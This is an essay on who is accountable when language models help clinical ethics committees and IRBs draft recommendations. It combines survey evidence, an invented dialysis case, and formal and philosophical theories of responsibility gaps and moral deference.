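# Who answers for an ethics recommendation shaped by a language model

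## How ethics recommendations are made and where language models enter

An ethics recommendation is advice or a ruling on what people may or should do in a medical case or a research study. Two kinds of committee produce most of them. A clinical ethics committee works inside a hospital and helps staff, patients and families with hard cases, such as whether to stop life support or who speaks for a patient who cannot speak. A research ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB), reads plans for studies on people and decides whether they may begin. Both have always relied on people to read documents, discuss them and write up a conclusion. People have now begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text from written requests, for some of that reading and writing. If a recommendation produced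 this way is wrong, someone should answer for it, but it can be hard to say who.

### The two kinds of committee

Clinical ethics committees include physicians, nurses, social workers and chaplains from the hospital, and often a lawyer and someone from the local community. In many hospitals, a single ethics consultant or a small team handles most requests and takes only the harder ones to the full committee. By the late 2010s, US hospitals held about 68,000 ethics consultations a year, but these were spread unevenly. The median hospital held three, so the members of a typical committee get little practice.

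Ethics committees normally give advice. The patient makes the decision, or a surrogate with legal standing to speak for the patient does if the patient cannot. The attending physician, who is in charge of the patient's care, acts on that decision. The weight given to the committee's advice differs between hospitals. The sociologist Will Schupmann interviewed 31 clinical ethicists in 2021 and found that consultation services vary significantly in their authority, according to Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* The law can also make a committee's finding more than advice, as in Texas, where it has legal effect in some disputes over life-sustaining treatment. When a patient who cannot decide has no surrogate, nobody outside the hospital is in a position to reject the advice, so it comes close to settling the matter.

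A research ethics committee can block a study. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) traces this power to past abuses in experiments on people, after which most jurisdictions made review of biomedical studies a legal requirement. Studies ask people to accept risk largely for the benefit of others, and the investigator proposing a study usually has a career interest in going ahead, so lawmakers require approval first. It makes sense that hospital committees lack this power, because a patient already has the right to refuse treatment and a physician who owes them care, and a general veto would override both.

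Members of an IRB don't have to be experts in ethics. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Joel Seah, a bioethics researcher at the National University of Singapore, lists the usual members as clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people, and says many boards include no research ethicist or moral philosopher. Seah worries that such members may be less able to challenge a model's ethical analysis than a physician is to challenge its medical advice.

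### From request to action

In a hospital, an ethics recommendation begins with a request, usually from a physician or nurse. Ethicists at Strong Memorial Hospital in Rochester, New York, record who asked, the main ethical issue, where in the hospital the patient is, the time they spent, and their analysis and recommendation, according to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education*.

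The consultant then reads the patient's chart. For someone with a long illness, that can mean thousands of pages, so summarising is the obvious place to bring in a model. A summary can state something false or leave something out. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader who doubts a statement can check it against the chart, but nothing in the summary prompts anyone to look for what is missing. The chart may also already contain machine-written text, since health systems use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) for clinical documentation (Stroud and Sharp, 2026, *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*).

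Next the consultant works out what the ethical question is. A model can list the issues at this step, but the list will have a slant. In experiments that the bioethicist Vasiliki Rahimzadeh describes in *Ethicists Can Proactively Prepare for AI Systems*, ChatGPT favoured principlism, which weighs autonomy, benefit, avoidance of harm, and justice. It applied other approaches only when the researchers asked for them. A committee that starts from such a list may not notice that it has also adopted a framework.

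Consultants then turn to precedents and authorities. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's professional body, expects their recommendations to fit the scholarly literature, professional statements, law and policy. A model can search for these sources quickly. Judging whether it has found the right ones is harder, partly because little is known about which ones consultants themselves use. No study had examined this before *On What Grounds?* (2025), a pilot survey of consultants and educators.

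Finally, someone drafts the recommendation, the committee discusses it, and the consultant enters it in the chart. The attending physician then decides whether to follow it. A model can also write the draft, but a good deal of a consultation happens in conversation. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs an ethics centre at a Washington hospital, says in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) that talking to patients, their representatives and staff very often resolves a disagreement that seemed entrenched, or turns up a fact that changes the answer. A draft that a model writes from the chart alone doesn't include anything learned or resolved in these conversations.

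Research review relies on documents at every stage, so a model has more places to enter. An investigator writes a protocol (the plan of the study) and a consent form. Office staff check that the application is complete and sort it by risk. Reviewers read it, and the committee approves it, asks for changes or refuses. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes models for this work, with extra training on IRB literature and an institution's own data. In a Spirit of Science Policy interview, also titled *Chat-IRB?*, a member of that team counts pre-review screening and protocol summaries among the simple uses. A more substantive use is a model that prompts the committee to reconsider, or further justify, a decision that departs from its own precedents.

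That ranking measures how much judgement the model exercises, but it is a poor guide to risk. Every later reader depends on the summary, and errors in it go uncorrected unless someone goes back to the original.

### What committees and clinicians actually use

Evidence of language model use in 2025 and 2026 is thin. Most of it concerns research ethics, and much of that concerns applicants rather than the committees that review their applications. Appalachian State University's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* describes a tool in service since June 2025. A researcher uploads a draft application and within 15 to 30 seconds gets comments on matters such as risk, recruitment and conflicts of interest, and on whether the study might qualify for exemption. The tool is appealing because more than 80% of the applications the university's IRB receives need some editing. The university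 presents it as drafting support that does not replace review. Administrators can rewrite the model's standing instructions themselves, so what an applicant learns about risk depends partly on their wording. Northeastern University takes a simpler approach. Its *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers ready-made prompts for having Claude check their documents against IRB regulations and university policy before they submit.

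Accounts conflict on whether ethics committees use AI in their own work. Seah told Kusterbeck in November 2025 that IRBs were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews, and predicted that commercial boards would be first. Two months earlier, Univo IRB, a commercial board, had announced an AI workflow that flags complex or ambiguous issues for its members to discuss. The company credits the workflow with cutting turnaround times by up to 60%, but the figure comes from a press release and has no published method. The release does not specify whether a language model does the flagging, so Seah may still have been right. In March 2026, Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) called AI a routine part of preparing and reviewing research proposals, though Advarra sells such reviews. German committees, meeting in November 2026, agreed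 that AI may support their work while humans remain responsible for the decisions, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported.

Other projects were not yet in routine use when their developers described them. UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025) reports that the University of California, San Francisco, was working with the software company Huron on checks to validate determinations and flag compliance gaps, with the eventual aim of reviewing whole applications before submission. Morningstar's *AI & IRB Administration* (about 2024) presents a deliberately small proof of concept at the University of Texas at Arlington, where three and a half staff handled about 700 submissions a year.

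*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test, which was done in Japan. The researchers took one fictional protocol, for a trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab, from the health ministry's training materials. They set up four customised versions of ChatGPT, each with fixed instructions to extract one kind of information. One covered the study's aims and background, one covered its design, and two covered risks and benefits to participants, in the protocol and in the consent form. They ran each version ten times on GPT-4 and ten times on GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, for a total of 80 runs. Every run on design, risks and benefits matched the source. On aims and background, GPT-4o was fully accurate in eight of its ten runs and GPT-4 in three of its ten, and the rest were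 partly accurate.

Ten more runs used GPT-4o with a plain instruction to act as an IRB reviewer and extract the benefits to participants. These runs listed between three and eight benefits, whereas the customised version had listed the same two every time. The benefits listed under the plain instruction included compensation for health risks and protection of personal information, which many reviewers would not count as benefits of a study.

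These are good scores for a narrow task. The researchers had told the customised versions which numbered sections of the documents held the risks and benefits, but a hospital chart has no numbered section for what a patient once told a nurse. A single researcher scored all the outputs, and the team did not compare them with a human board's work. Newer models would very likely extract more accurately, but Fukataki and colleagues tested only extraction and left ethical judgement to later phases.

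EthicAlly, a prototype that Grohmann built at the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation, comes closer to making a judgement. A social scientist enters a field, a country and a research proposal, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 returns a structured report in 30 to 60 seconds. The report assesses the proposal against principles such as informed consent and confidentiality, gives an ethical risk score from 1 to 5, and suggests remedies. Grohmann does not propose to automate committee decisions, and the website directs users to their own committee for advice. But Austrian law does not require review of social science research, and some researchers there have no committee to consult, so the score may be the only outside opinion their study gets.

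There is even less evidence on the clinical side. The title of Kusterbeck's 2024 article says that clinicians are turning to AI tools for ethical decisions, but the article gives no figures on how many do and consists mainly of ethicists' worries. Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, fears that clinicians will use a chatbot to avoid a consultation, because an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague who has written a note in the chart. Klugman tested Google's Gemini on hypothetical cases, including one about an unconscious patient with no surrogate or family. Its answers became less certain as the cases became more detailed, and it recommended an ethics consultation in every case.

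Researchers now ask language models directly for a verdict on ethical dilemmas. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026) put 60 dilemmas to five models and recorded each model's yes or no answer, stated confidence and reason. A group in Munich had earlier written an algorithm specifically to advise on moral dilemmas in the clinic. Its lead author, Lukas Meier, describes it in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* as an example for discussion and not a product for use on patients.

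Private use is probably more common than any of this shows. Chatbots are easy to access by phone, and Rahimzadeh's warning that ethicists must never give patients' identifying details to public AI tools suggests that some are tempted to. Nobody seems to have counted how often ethicists use chatbots privately.

### Accountability, answerability, liability and blame

Brian Earp, a bioethicist who worked with Seah on the IRB proposal, raised a question with Kusterbeck: if the AI misses something important, who is ultimately responsible? The word "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

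Accountability is the most useful of them here. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in a 2007 article as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements must be present. A hospital that publishes its ethics policy but lets nobody question how a committee applied it is transparent but not accountable.

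The definition makes a vague complaint checkable, because one can ask who can question a committee and what happens if its answers are bad. These questions are easy to answer for an American IRB, since federal regulators inspect boards. For a clinical ethics committee, the forum is often hard to find. About 19% of US hospitals formally evaluated their ethics consultation service by the late 2010s, down from 28% in 2000.

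Answerability is the part of accountability that requires a person to be able to give their own reasons for a judgement. A committee member who can only repeat the draft is not answerable in this sense, even if they are willing to take the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, whether or not anyone can give reasons. For example, a hospital may owe damages for an employee's negligence even if its directors knew nothing of the case. Blame is a judgement by colleagues, relatives or the press that a person did wrong. It does not reliably fall on the people who are answerable or liable, and it can fall on whoever was closest to the harm.

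### An invented case

In a fictional case, a patient on dialysis has lost the capacity to make decisions and has no known family. The hospital's ethics consultant uses a language model licensed by the hospital to summarise the patient's long chart and draft a recommendation. The draft recommends stopping treatment. The ethics committee's chair edits it lightly, and the committee approves it 7 to 0 in twelve minutes. The attending physician follows the recommendation and stops the dialysis, without which a patient with kidney failure usually dies within days or weeks. The model's summary had left out a note in the chart recording that the patient did not want treatment stopped.

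Several parties besides the people in the room contributed to the recommendation. The hospital is the deployer, the institution that put the tool into use. It bought the licence from a vendor, which may have built its product on a language model trained by another company, the model developer. Neither the vendor nor the developer had any contact with the patient. The consultant could have opened the full chart, and presumably the physician could have too. The members voted on a page or two of text that gave them no reason to ask for more.

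Bovens's forum is missing as well, because this patient has no one who would question the decision. In most cases of this kind, a daughter or a brother would want to know why the hospital stopped treatment and would ask whether the patient had ever said anything about it. Here, no one will find the note unless someone in the hospital goes back to the chart.

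## How responsibility divides when many people and a model shape one recommendation

### Control and knowledge along the chain

Philosophers usually count someone as morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were bringing about. Kiener (2025) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. In the dialysis case, several people meet one of the conditions fairly well, but hardly anyone meets both.

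The model developer had the most influence over how the model summarises, and its engineers surely knew that summaries sometimes leave things out. But they had never heard of this patient and could not have stopped this summary. The vendor decided how its product displays a summary, possibly including whether each sentence links to a page of the chart. The hospital's managers, who also knew nothing of the patient, chose the product and could have required staff to search the chart for the patient's wishes before any discussion of stopping treatment.

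The consultant comes closest to meeting both conditions. They asked for the summary and had access to the chart, which contained the missing fact. The committee members had one vote each and could ask questions, but knew only what was in the draft. The physician had complete control over whether the dialysis stopped, but relied on information that had passed through the model, the consultant and the committee.

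People closer to the bedside have more control over the patient's treatment but know less about what is in the chart. The people who know best how the tool fails are furthest from the bedside and have no say over the patient's care. Still, ignorance is a good excuse only when finding out would have been hard. Nobody could read the chart's thousands of pages in a twelve-minute meeting, but someone could have searched them beforehand for the patient's own words.

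### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Thompson (1980) described a similar difficulty in government, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People commonly respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means. In the dialysis case, blaming the chair for everything would ignore how little the chair knew, and blaming "the committee" would excuse each member.

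Thompson would instead ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they did so willingly. A committee member might answer the first question with the excuse that the recommendation would have passed without their vote, and the consultant might answer the second by saying they didn't know about the note. Thompson wants to examine when such excuses remove or reduce responsibility. This approach works as well for a hospital committee as for a government department, but someone has to ask the questions, and the dialysis patient has no one to ask them.

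People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that neither can be responsible for the behaviour of a machine that learns, because neither can predict it, even in principle. On this view, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

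Matthias's argument fits the dialysis case only partly. Nobody could have predicted that this summary would omit this note, but a hospital that puts thousands of charts through a summariser can be confident that some summaries will leave out something important. That knowledge is enough to create a duty to take precautions. The argument may excuse people for the omission, but not for having no way to catch it.

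### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described just one of four responsibility gaps, and that complicated organisations can create them even without a learning machine. Their examples come mainly from self-driving cars, weapons, medical diagnosis and public administration, so it isn't obvious which of the gaps an ethics recommendation creates.

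A culpability gap arises when people act wrongly but all have a legitimate excuse, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or avoided the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses will have less reason to be careful. In the dialysis case the gap is only partial, because the members have a fairly good excuse but the consultant, who could have checked, does not.

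Moral accountability is the ordinary duty to explain one's reasons to other people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis that came from an AI system. This gap in accountability is probably wider for ethics advice than for diagnosis. A doctor who can't explain a correct diagnosis can still point to a biopsy or to the patient's recovery. An ethics recommendation rarely has such an independent test, so it has little support if nobody can explain the reasons for it.

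Public accountability is the duty of people with a public function to explain their actions in a forum such as the one Bovens described. The worry here is who exercises discretion. When public agencies automate decisions, much of the discretion moves from the officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work the public rarely sees. This worry applies to research ethics committees because they have the legal power to stop studies. The administrators who write the instructions for Appalachian State's proofreading tool already hold a little of this discretion. The worry applies less clearly to a private hospital's advisory committee, unless the law gives its findings some force.

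Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. People may not realize they have this duty. A vendor's engineers, for instance, might think of a summary as clerical work with no ethical content. Others recognize the duty but lack the training or time to act on it, or can't resist pressure from their superiors. A consultant with five requests waiting may know they should open the chart but not have time. A hospital can do more to close this gap in responsibility than any other, because it exists before any patient is harmed.

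### The arithmetic of a vote

The excuse that "it would have passed without me" can be analyzed mathematically. By the simplest test of causation, a person caused an outcome if it would have been different without their action. In a 7 to 0 vote, any one member could have switched sides without changing the result, so the test, taken literally, implies that nobody caused it.

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern avoid this absurdity by measuring how far each vote was from being decisive. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make theirs decisive. Someone who did not contribute to the outcome, such as a member who voted against it, has degree 0.

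In a committee of seven, four votes are a majority. If the vote is 4 to 3, each of the four majority votes is already decisive. No other vote has to change, so k = 0 and each of those four members has degree 1. If the vote is 7 to 0, three other members would have to switch, making it 4 to 3, before a member's vote became decisive, so k = 3 and each member has degree 1/4.

| Vote | Other votes that must change (k) | Degree for each majority member |
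|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 to 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 7 to 0 | 3 | 1/4 |

These degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 4 for the four members of the majority in the 4 to 3 vote, and to 1.75 for the seven members in the unanimous vote. Halpern's later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the degree lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability.

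Suppose the dialysis committee would have split 4 to 3 if its members had worked from the chart, but a fluent draft persuaded the three doubters. Each of the original four then has a degree of responsibility of 1/4 instead of 1, although they voted as they would have anyway. A draft that produces unanimity lowers the responsibility of every member who would have been decisive in a close vote, and it gives all seven a better excuse.

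If every member voted as the draft recommended, the draft's degree of responsibility is 1, because a draft recommending the opposite would have reversed the result without any other change. Chockler and Halpern suggest using their measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since nothing else will catch the failure of a component with degree 1. If all seven votes depend on one draft, the committee has a single point of failure. The measure therefore assigns the highest degree of responsibility to a text, which can't answer for anything.

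Each member's degree of responsibility also depends on which action one measures. Suppose any member could have asked to see the chart, and opening it would have revealed the note. Then each member's failure to ask was decisive, because one request would have been enough. The same seven people each have degree 1/4 for voting and degree 1 for not asking. The second description seems closer to what went wrong, and it makes "it would have passed without me" a much weaker excuse.

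The formula assumes that everything relevant is known, so Chockler and Halpern add a separate measure, the degree of blame, for people who act under uncertainty. It is the average of a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

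If a member in the dialysis case expects a unanimous vote and thinks there is a 2% chance that the summary left out a refusal to stop treatment, their degree of blame for overriding the patient is 0.02 × 1/4, or 0.005. If they had read the note and voted the same way, it would be 1/4. Chockler and Halpern observe that a court may care less about what a doctor knew than about what the doctor should have known. The degree of blame here depends almost entirely on which of those standards is used, and the formula does not determine whether a committee member should have read the chart.

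Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, though they accept that moral judgements need both. Their measure also ignores why the members agreed. If seven people each read the chart and reach the same view, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/4, and so does each of seven who skimmed the draft, even though only the first group could explain its decision. A low degree therefore doesn't show that a member has little to answer for. A later section covers experiments on whether members feel less responsible in a unanimous vote.

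### Gaps and diffusion in a chain of decisions

Chockler and Halpern measure how close a person came to making the difference. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter, all-or-nothing definition. They consider people who act once each, in a fixed order, knowing what everyone before them has done. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if they could have guaranteed a good one, whatever the people after them did. A mechanism has a responsibility gap if a bad outcome can occur with nobody responsible, and diffusion of responsibility if two or more people can be responsible at once. Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion as a problem because each person can blame another, or wait for another to step in.

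They illustrate this with a dance team, Ann, Bob and Charles, that must field a woman and a man in the same colour. If all three choose their costumes separately and the colours clash, nobody could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, both Bob and Charles could have matched her, so there is diffusion. If Ann chooses last, she alone could have guaranteed a match, so there is neither a gap nor diffusion.

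A fixed order with a last decider does not always solve the problem. In many US states, a prisoner facing execution gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. An innocent prisoner can therefore be executed with no one responsible under the definition. A hospital would have the same structure if it continued a disputed treatment only when the committee and the physician both agreed.

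Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether a mechanism is free of gaps, diffusion, or both is computationally hard, though they say that mechanisms free of both are abundant. In the terms of complexity theory, deciding whether a mechanism is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete, and deciding whether it is free of both is Π₂-complete. Roughly, the subscript counts how many times a question alternates between "for every" and "there is", and each extra alternation is thought to make the problem harder. This difficulty matters for a large network of people and software agents with rules written as a compact formula, but matters little for a seven-member committee, which has only 128 possible patterns of yes and no votes.

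Naumov and Tao (2025) show in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone can see the earlier steps is free of responsibility gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, it reaches a point where one person can secure either outcome alone. For example, a dean may decide a question or hand it to a committee of three. The dean is responsible whatever the committee does, because the dean could have decided the question personally, and no committee member is ever responsible. In a companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that a step-by-step procedure free of diffusion of responsibility must also be an elected dictatorship. If such a procedure involves only two people, one of them must be an outright dictator.

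Clinical ethics advice already works this way. The committee recommends, but the attending physician can continue or stop the dialysis regardless. On this account, the physician alone is responsible because only the physician could have guaranteed that the dialysis continued. That leaves no responsibility gap and no diffusion of responsibility. But it also excludes anyone who only made the bad outcome much more likely, including the consultant who never opened the chart. The draft bears no responsibility on this account, although it had degree 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure.

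A research ethics committee makes the decision itself, so no single person has the final say. If a bad study is approved 7 to 0, there is a responsibility gap, because no member could have guaranteed refusal. If it is approved 4 to 3, responsibility depends on how the members vote. In a secret ballot, nobody is responsible, because nobody could be sure how the others would vote. If the members vote aloud in turn, the order matters. When all four supporters vote first, approval is settled before the opponents vote, and nobody is responsible. When the three opponents vote first, all four supporters are responsible, because each could have cast the fourth vote against. When the third opponent votes sixth and a supporter votes last, only that last supporter is responsible, because the other three voted when there were at most two votes against and could not have guaranteed refusal. It seems unlikely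 that moral responsibility depends this much on voting order, which is a reason to use the definition to design procedures and not to allocate blame.

The definition also needs a condition about knowledge. Naumov and Tao discuss Bob, who must pick one of two straws without knowing which is short. One of the straws would get Bob the result he wants, but he doesn't know which, so it makes no sense to blame him for picking wrongly. Naumov and Tao therefore require that a responsible person also knew how to reach the other outcome. Without perfect information, an elected dictatorship in the original sense no longer guarantees that someone is responsible.

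If the aim is to do what the patient wanted, the physician is in Bob's position. Whether to continue treatment depended on whether the patient wanted it, and the committee's advice gave the physician no way to tell. But unlike Bob, the physician could check the chart. If that was a realistic option, the physician did know how to reach the right outcome, which was to read the patient's words and follow them. If the note is buried in thousands of pages and nobody has time to search, the physician can't realistically find it and the gap reopens. Naming a final decider therefore closes the gap only if that person also has the means to find out what the draft left out.

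The theorem about gaps covers only decisions with two possible outcomes. Naumov and Tao give an example with three options that has no gap and no dictator. Ethics advice often includes a third option, such as continuing dialysis for a month and then reviewing it.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues against both halting AI systems because of the supposed gap and trying to bridge it. In Tigard's view, responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. An interview with Philosophical Disquisitions, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, covers the three forms of responsibility that Tigard distinguishes: attributing an act to someone as an expression of who they are, holding them accountable, and asking them to answer for their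 reasons.

This argument is persuasive about much of the dialysis case. We don't need a new theory to criticise a consultant for not checking the chart or a hospital for not requiring it. Kiener reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility because many agents are responsible for the harm. That also seems right here, but it is little comfort to the patient, because if seven members, a consultant, a physician and three organisations are all responsible, each can blame the other eleven.

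Tigard's position is weakest on answerability. The hospital can discipline the consultant, and it can ask the members why they thought stopping treatment was right. If they can only repeat the draft, they are accountable but not answerable. The next section discusses whether a person can ever make a model's moral reasoning their own.

Another reply accepts that gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse when no one is to blame. Society tolerates this if engineers have reduced the risk as far as feasible and exposed no one to too much of it. By analogy, a hospital might accept that a small fraction of summaries will omit something important. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes agreed standards of care, which exist for bridges but not for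 AI. They also worry that technical experts would set the tolerance. That second objection is stronger for ethics advice, because whether missing one patient's refusal in a thousand is tolerable is itself an ethical question, and the vendor is a poor choice to answer it.

Nyholm and Lang think that opaque AI in healthcare creates gaps in responsibility, and that the people and organisations involved should fill them by volunteering to take some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. Their argument concerns systems for diagnosis and prognosis, where even an expert may be unable to see how the output came about. Much of the dialysis case is easier to check, since anyone could compare the summary with the chart. A hospital that volunteers to answer for every summary would give the patient's side somewhere to complain, but it should still make that comparison.

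### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. Engineers often say that a person controls a machine if their actions reliably cause its behaviour. By that standard, the consultant who typed the request and received the draft was in control. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard that applies to the people, the software and the rules taken together, and it has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

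Tracking requires that the whole system demonstrably responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The model doesn't have to do this alone, because the people around it can respond too. In the dialysis case, the most important reason was the patient's wish to continue. If the note had recorded the opposite wish, the summary would still have omitted it and the committee would still have voted 7 to 0, so the recommendation did not depend on what the patient wanted.

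One failure doesn't prove that the design is bad, since careful committees also miss things. But a hospital could run the same test on purpose, by adding a clear statement of the patient's wishes to some practice charts and checking whether the final recommendations change. If they don't, the hospital has found the problem before it affects a real patient.

It is harder to agree on which reasons are relevant to an ethics recommendation than to a self-driving car. Most people would accept safety, the rules of the road and the driver's destination as relevant to the car, but ethics committees exist partly because people disagree about what should count. If a model tends to frame cases in terms of principlism, as ChatGPT did in Rahimzadeh's experiments, a system can respond to every reason in that framework and still overlook what mattered to a family with a different outlook. A committee can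 use tracking to detect that a recommendation ignores the patient's wishes, but not to decide how much weight to give them.

Tracing requires at least one identifiable person for each relevant action of the system. That person must understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it, and be able to live up to that role. In the dialysis case, these qualities belong to different people. The developer's engineers understand the model's limits but have no role in the patient's care. The physician understands their duty to the patient but may not know that a model wrote the summary. The chair approved the recommendation but probably knew little about how such summaries fail.

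The consultant is the best candidate, but only if the hospital has taught them what the tool tends to omit and given them time to check for it. Without that training and time, naming the consultant as the responsible person would meet the hospital's paperwork requirements but not the tracing condition. It could also make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci intend tracing to prevent both scapegoating and impunity, but they do not specify how much knowledge or capacity is enough. For a consultant, a reasonable minimum would be knowing that a summary may leave out the patient's own words and having time to look for them.

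## Whether a person can answer for a moral judgement taken from a model

### Why reasons matter more in ethics than in diagnosis

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without fully knowing why it works. Few patients mind, because trials have shown that it does. People can likewise come to trust software that reads scans, because a hospital can count how often it is right.

An ethics committee can rarely rely on results in this way. If a hospital stops a patient's dialysis, the patient dies, as everyone expected, and the death doesn't show whether stopping was right. Some errors are discovered later, like the missed note in the dialysis case, but those are errors of fact. Once people agree on the facts, they still have to judge whether one consideration outweighs another, and they can check that judgement only by examining the reasons for it.

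Reasons are also much of what people want from an ethics consultation. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe a case that one of them handled as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during a hospital stay. Both his refusal and the thought of forcing the drugs on him distressed the nurses. The ethicist talked with them and agreed that staff may sometimes override a refusal, especially when a single dose will save a life. But staff would have to force this patient twice a day, indefinitely, and the drugs could help him in the long term only if he cooperated. The nurses could then explain to the patient's family and their own colleagues what to do and why, which a one-line verdict in favour of respecting his refusal would not have let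 them do.

Someone who signs an ethics recommendation has to be answerable for it, which means giving their own reasons for it. Well before language models existed, philosophers were arguing about whether people can do that for a moral judgement they took from someone else.

### Taking someone else's word on a moral question

Relying on moral testimony means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else said so. Many philosophers find this odd, even though people readily take each other's word about train times and drug doses. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys the possible explanations. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or people cannot pass it on by testimony. Perhaps deferring damages a person's character. Or perhaps people should make moral judgements using their own moral understanding, as Hills argued in a 2009 article.

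In that article, a woman called Eleanor enjoys eating meat but starts to wonder whether it is wrong. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is, and she believes it. Even if the friend is right, Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case.

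Sarah McGrath, in "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009), separates deference on moral questions from deference on facts. If a committee member accepts a kidney specialist's view that more dialysis would be cruel, because the specialist knows what it would do to the patient's body, the member is deferring mostly about facts, which isn't puzzling. The puzzle arises when two people have the same facts and one still takes the other's word for what is right. A model's draft both summarises the chart and weighs the moral considerations, so a member who adopts it may defer on both without noticing the difference.

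A blog post replying to Hills, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives people at best knowledge, not understanding. It denies that this makes relying on testimony bad, or that anyone would do better to disregard a reliable source. For a committee member who knows that they tend to dismiss the wishes of psychiatric patients, deferring to a fairer colleague is the responsible choice. Insisting on working out the judgement alone would put the member's moral development ahead of the patient's interests.

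Many committees get little practice or have no ethicist. If a model judges hard cases better than such a committee, most patients would presumably prefer the model's judgement, which is a serious argument for letting committees defer to models.

Eleanor only has to decide what to eat, but a committee has a duty to equip a physician to act and to explain the decision to other people. If the members just pass on a model's verdict, the physician could have asked the model directly. By deferring to the model, the committee might get the right answer and still be unable to do much of its job.

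*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that people merely defer to from testimony that they work through with the speaker, and argues that the second kind can produce moral understanding. The nurses in the HIV case learned from the ethicist in this way, by comparing their patient with one who needed a single dose. A committee could try the same with a model by raising objections and asking about similar cases, whereas approving a finished draft in twelve minutes is merely deferring to the model.

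### How much weight to give the draft

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a person should let a reliable authority's judgement replace their own reasons. If the authority is right more often than the person, mixing in the person's own view will only make the judgement less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects extending this argument to AI systems. Users may wrongly assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything the users know, and a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained output has no reasons left to work from.

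Lange proposes that people treat the output as one reason among others. They should still defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but should hold back in any of four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider.

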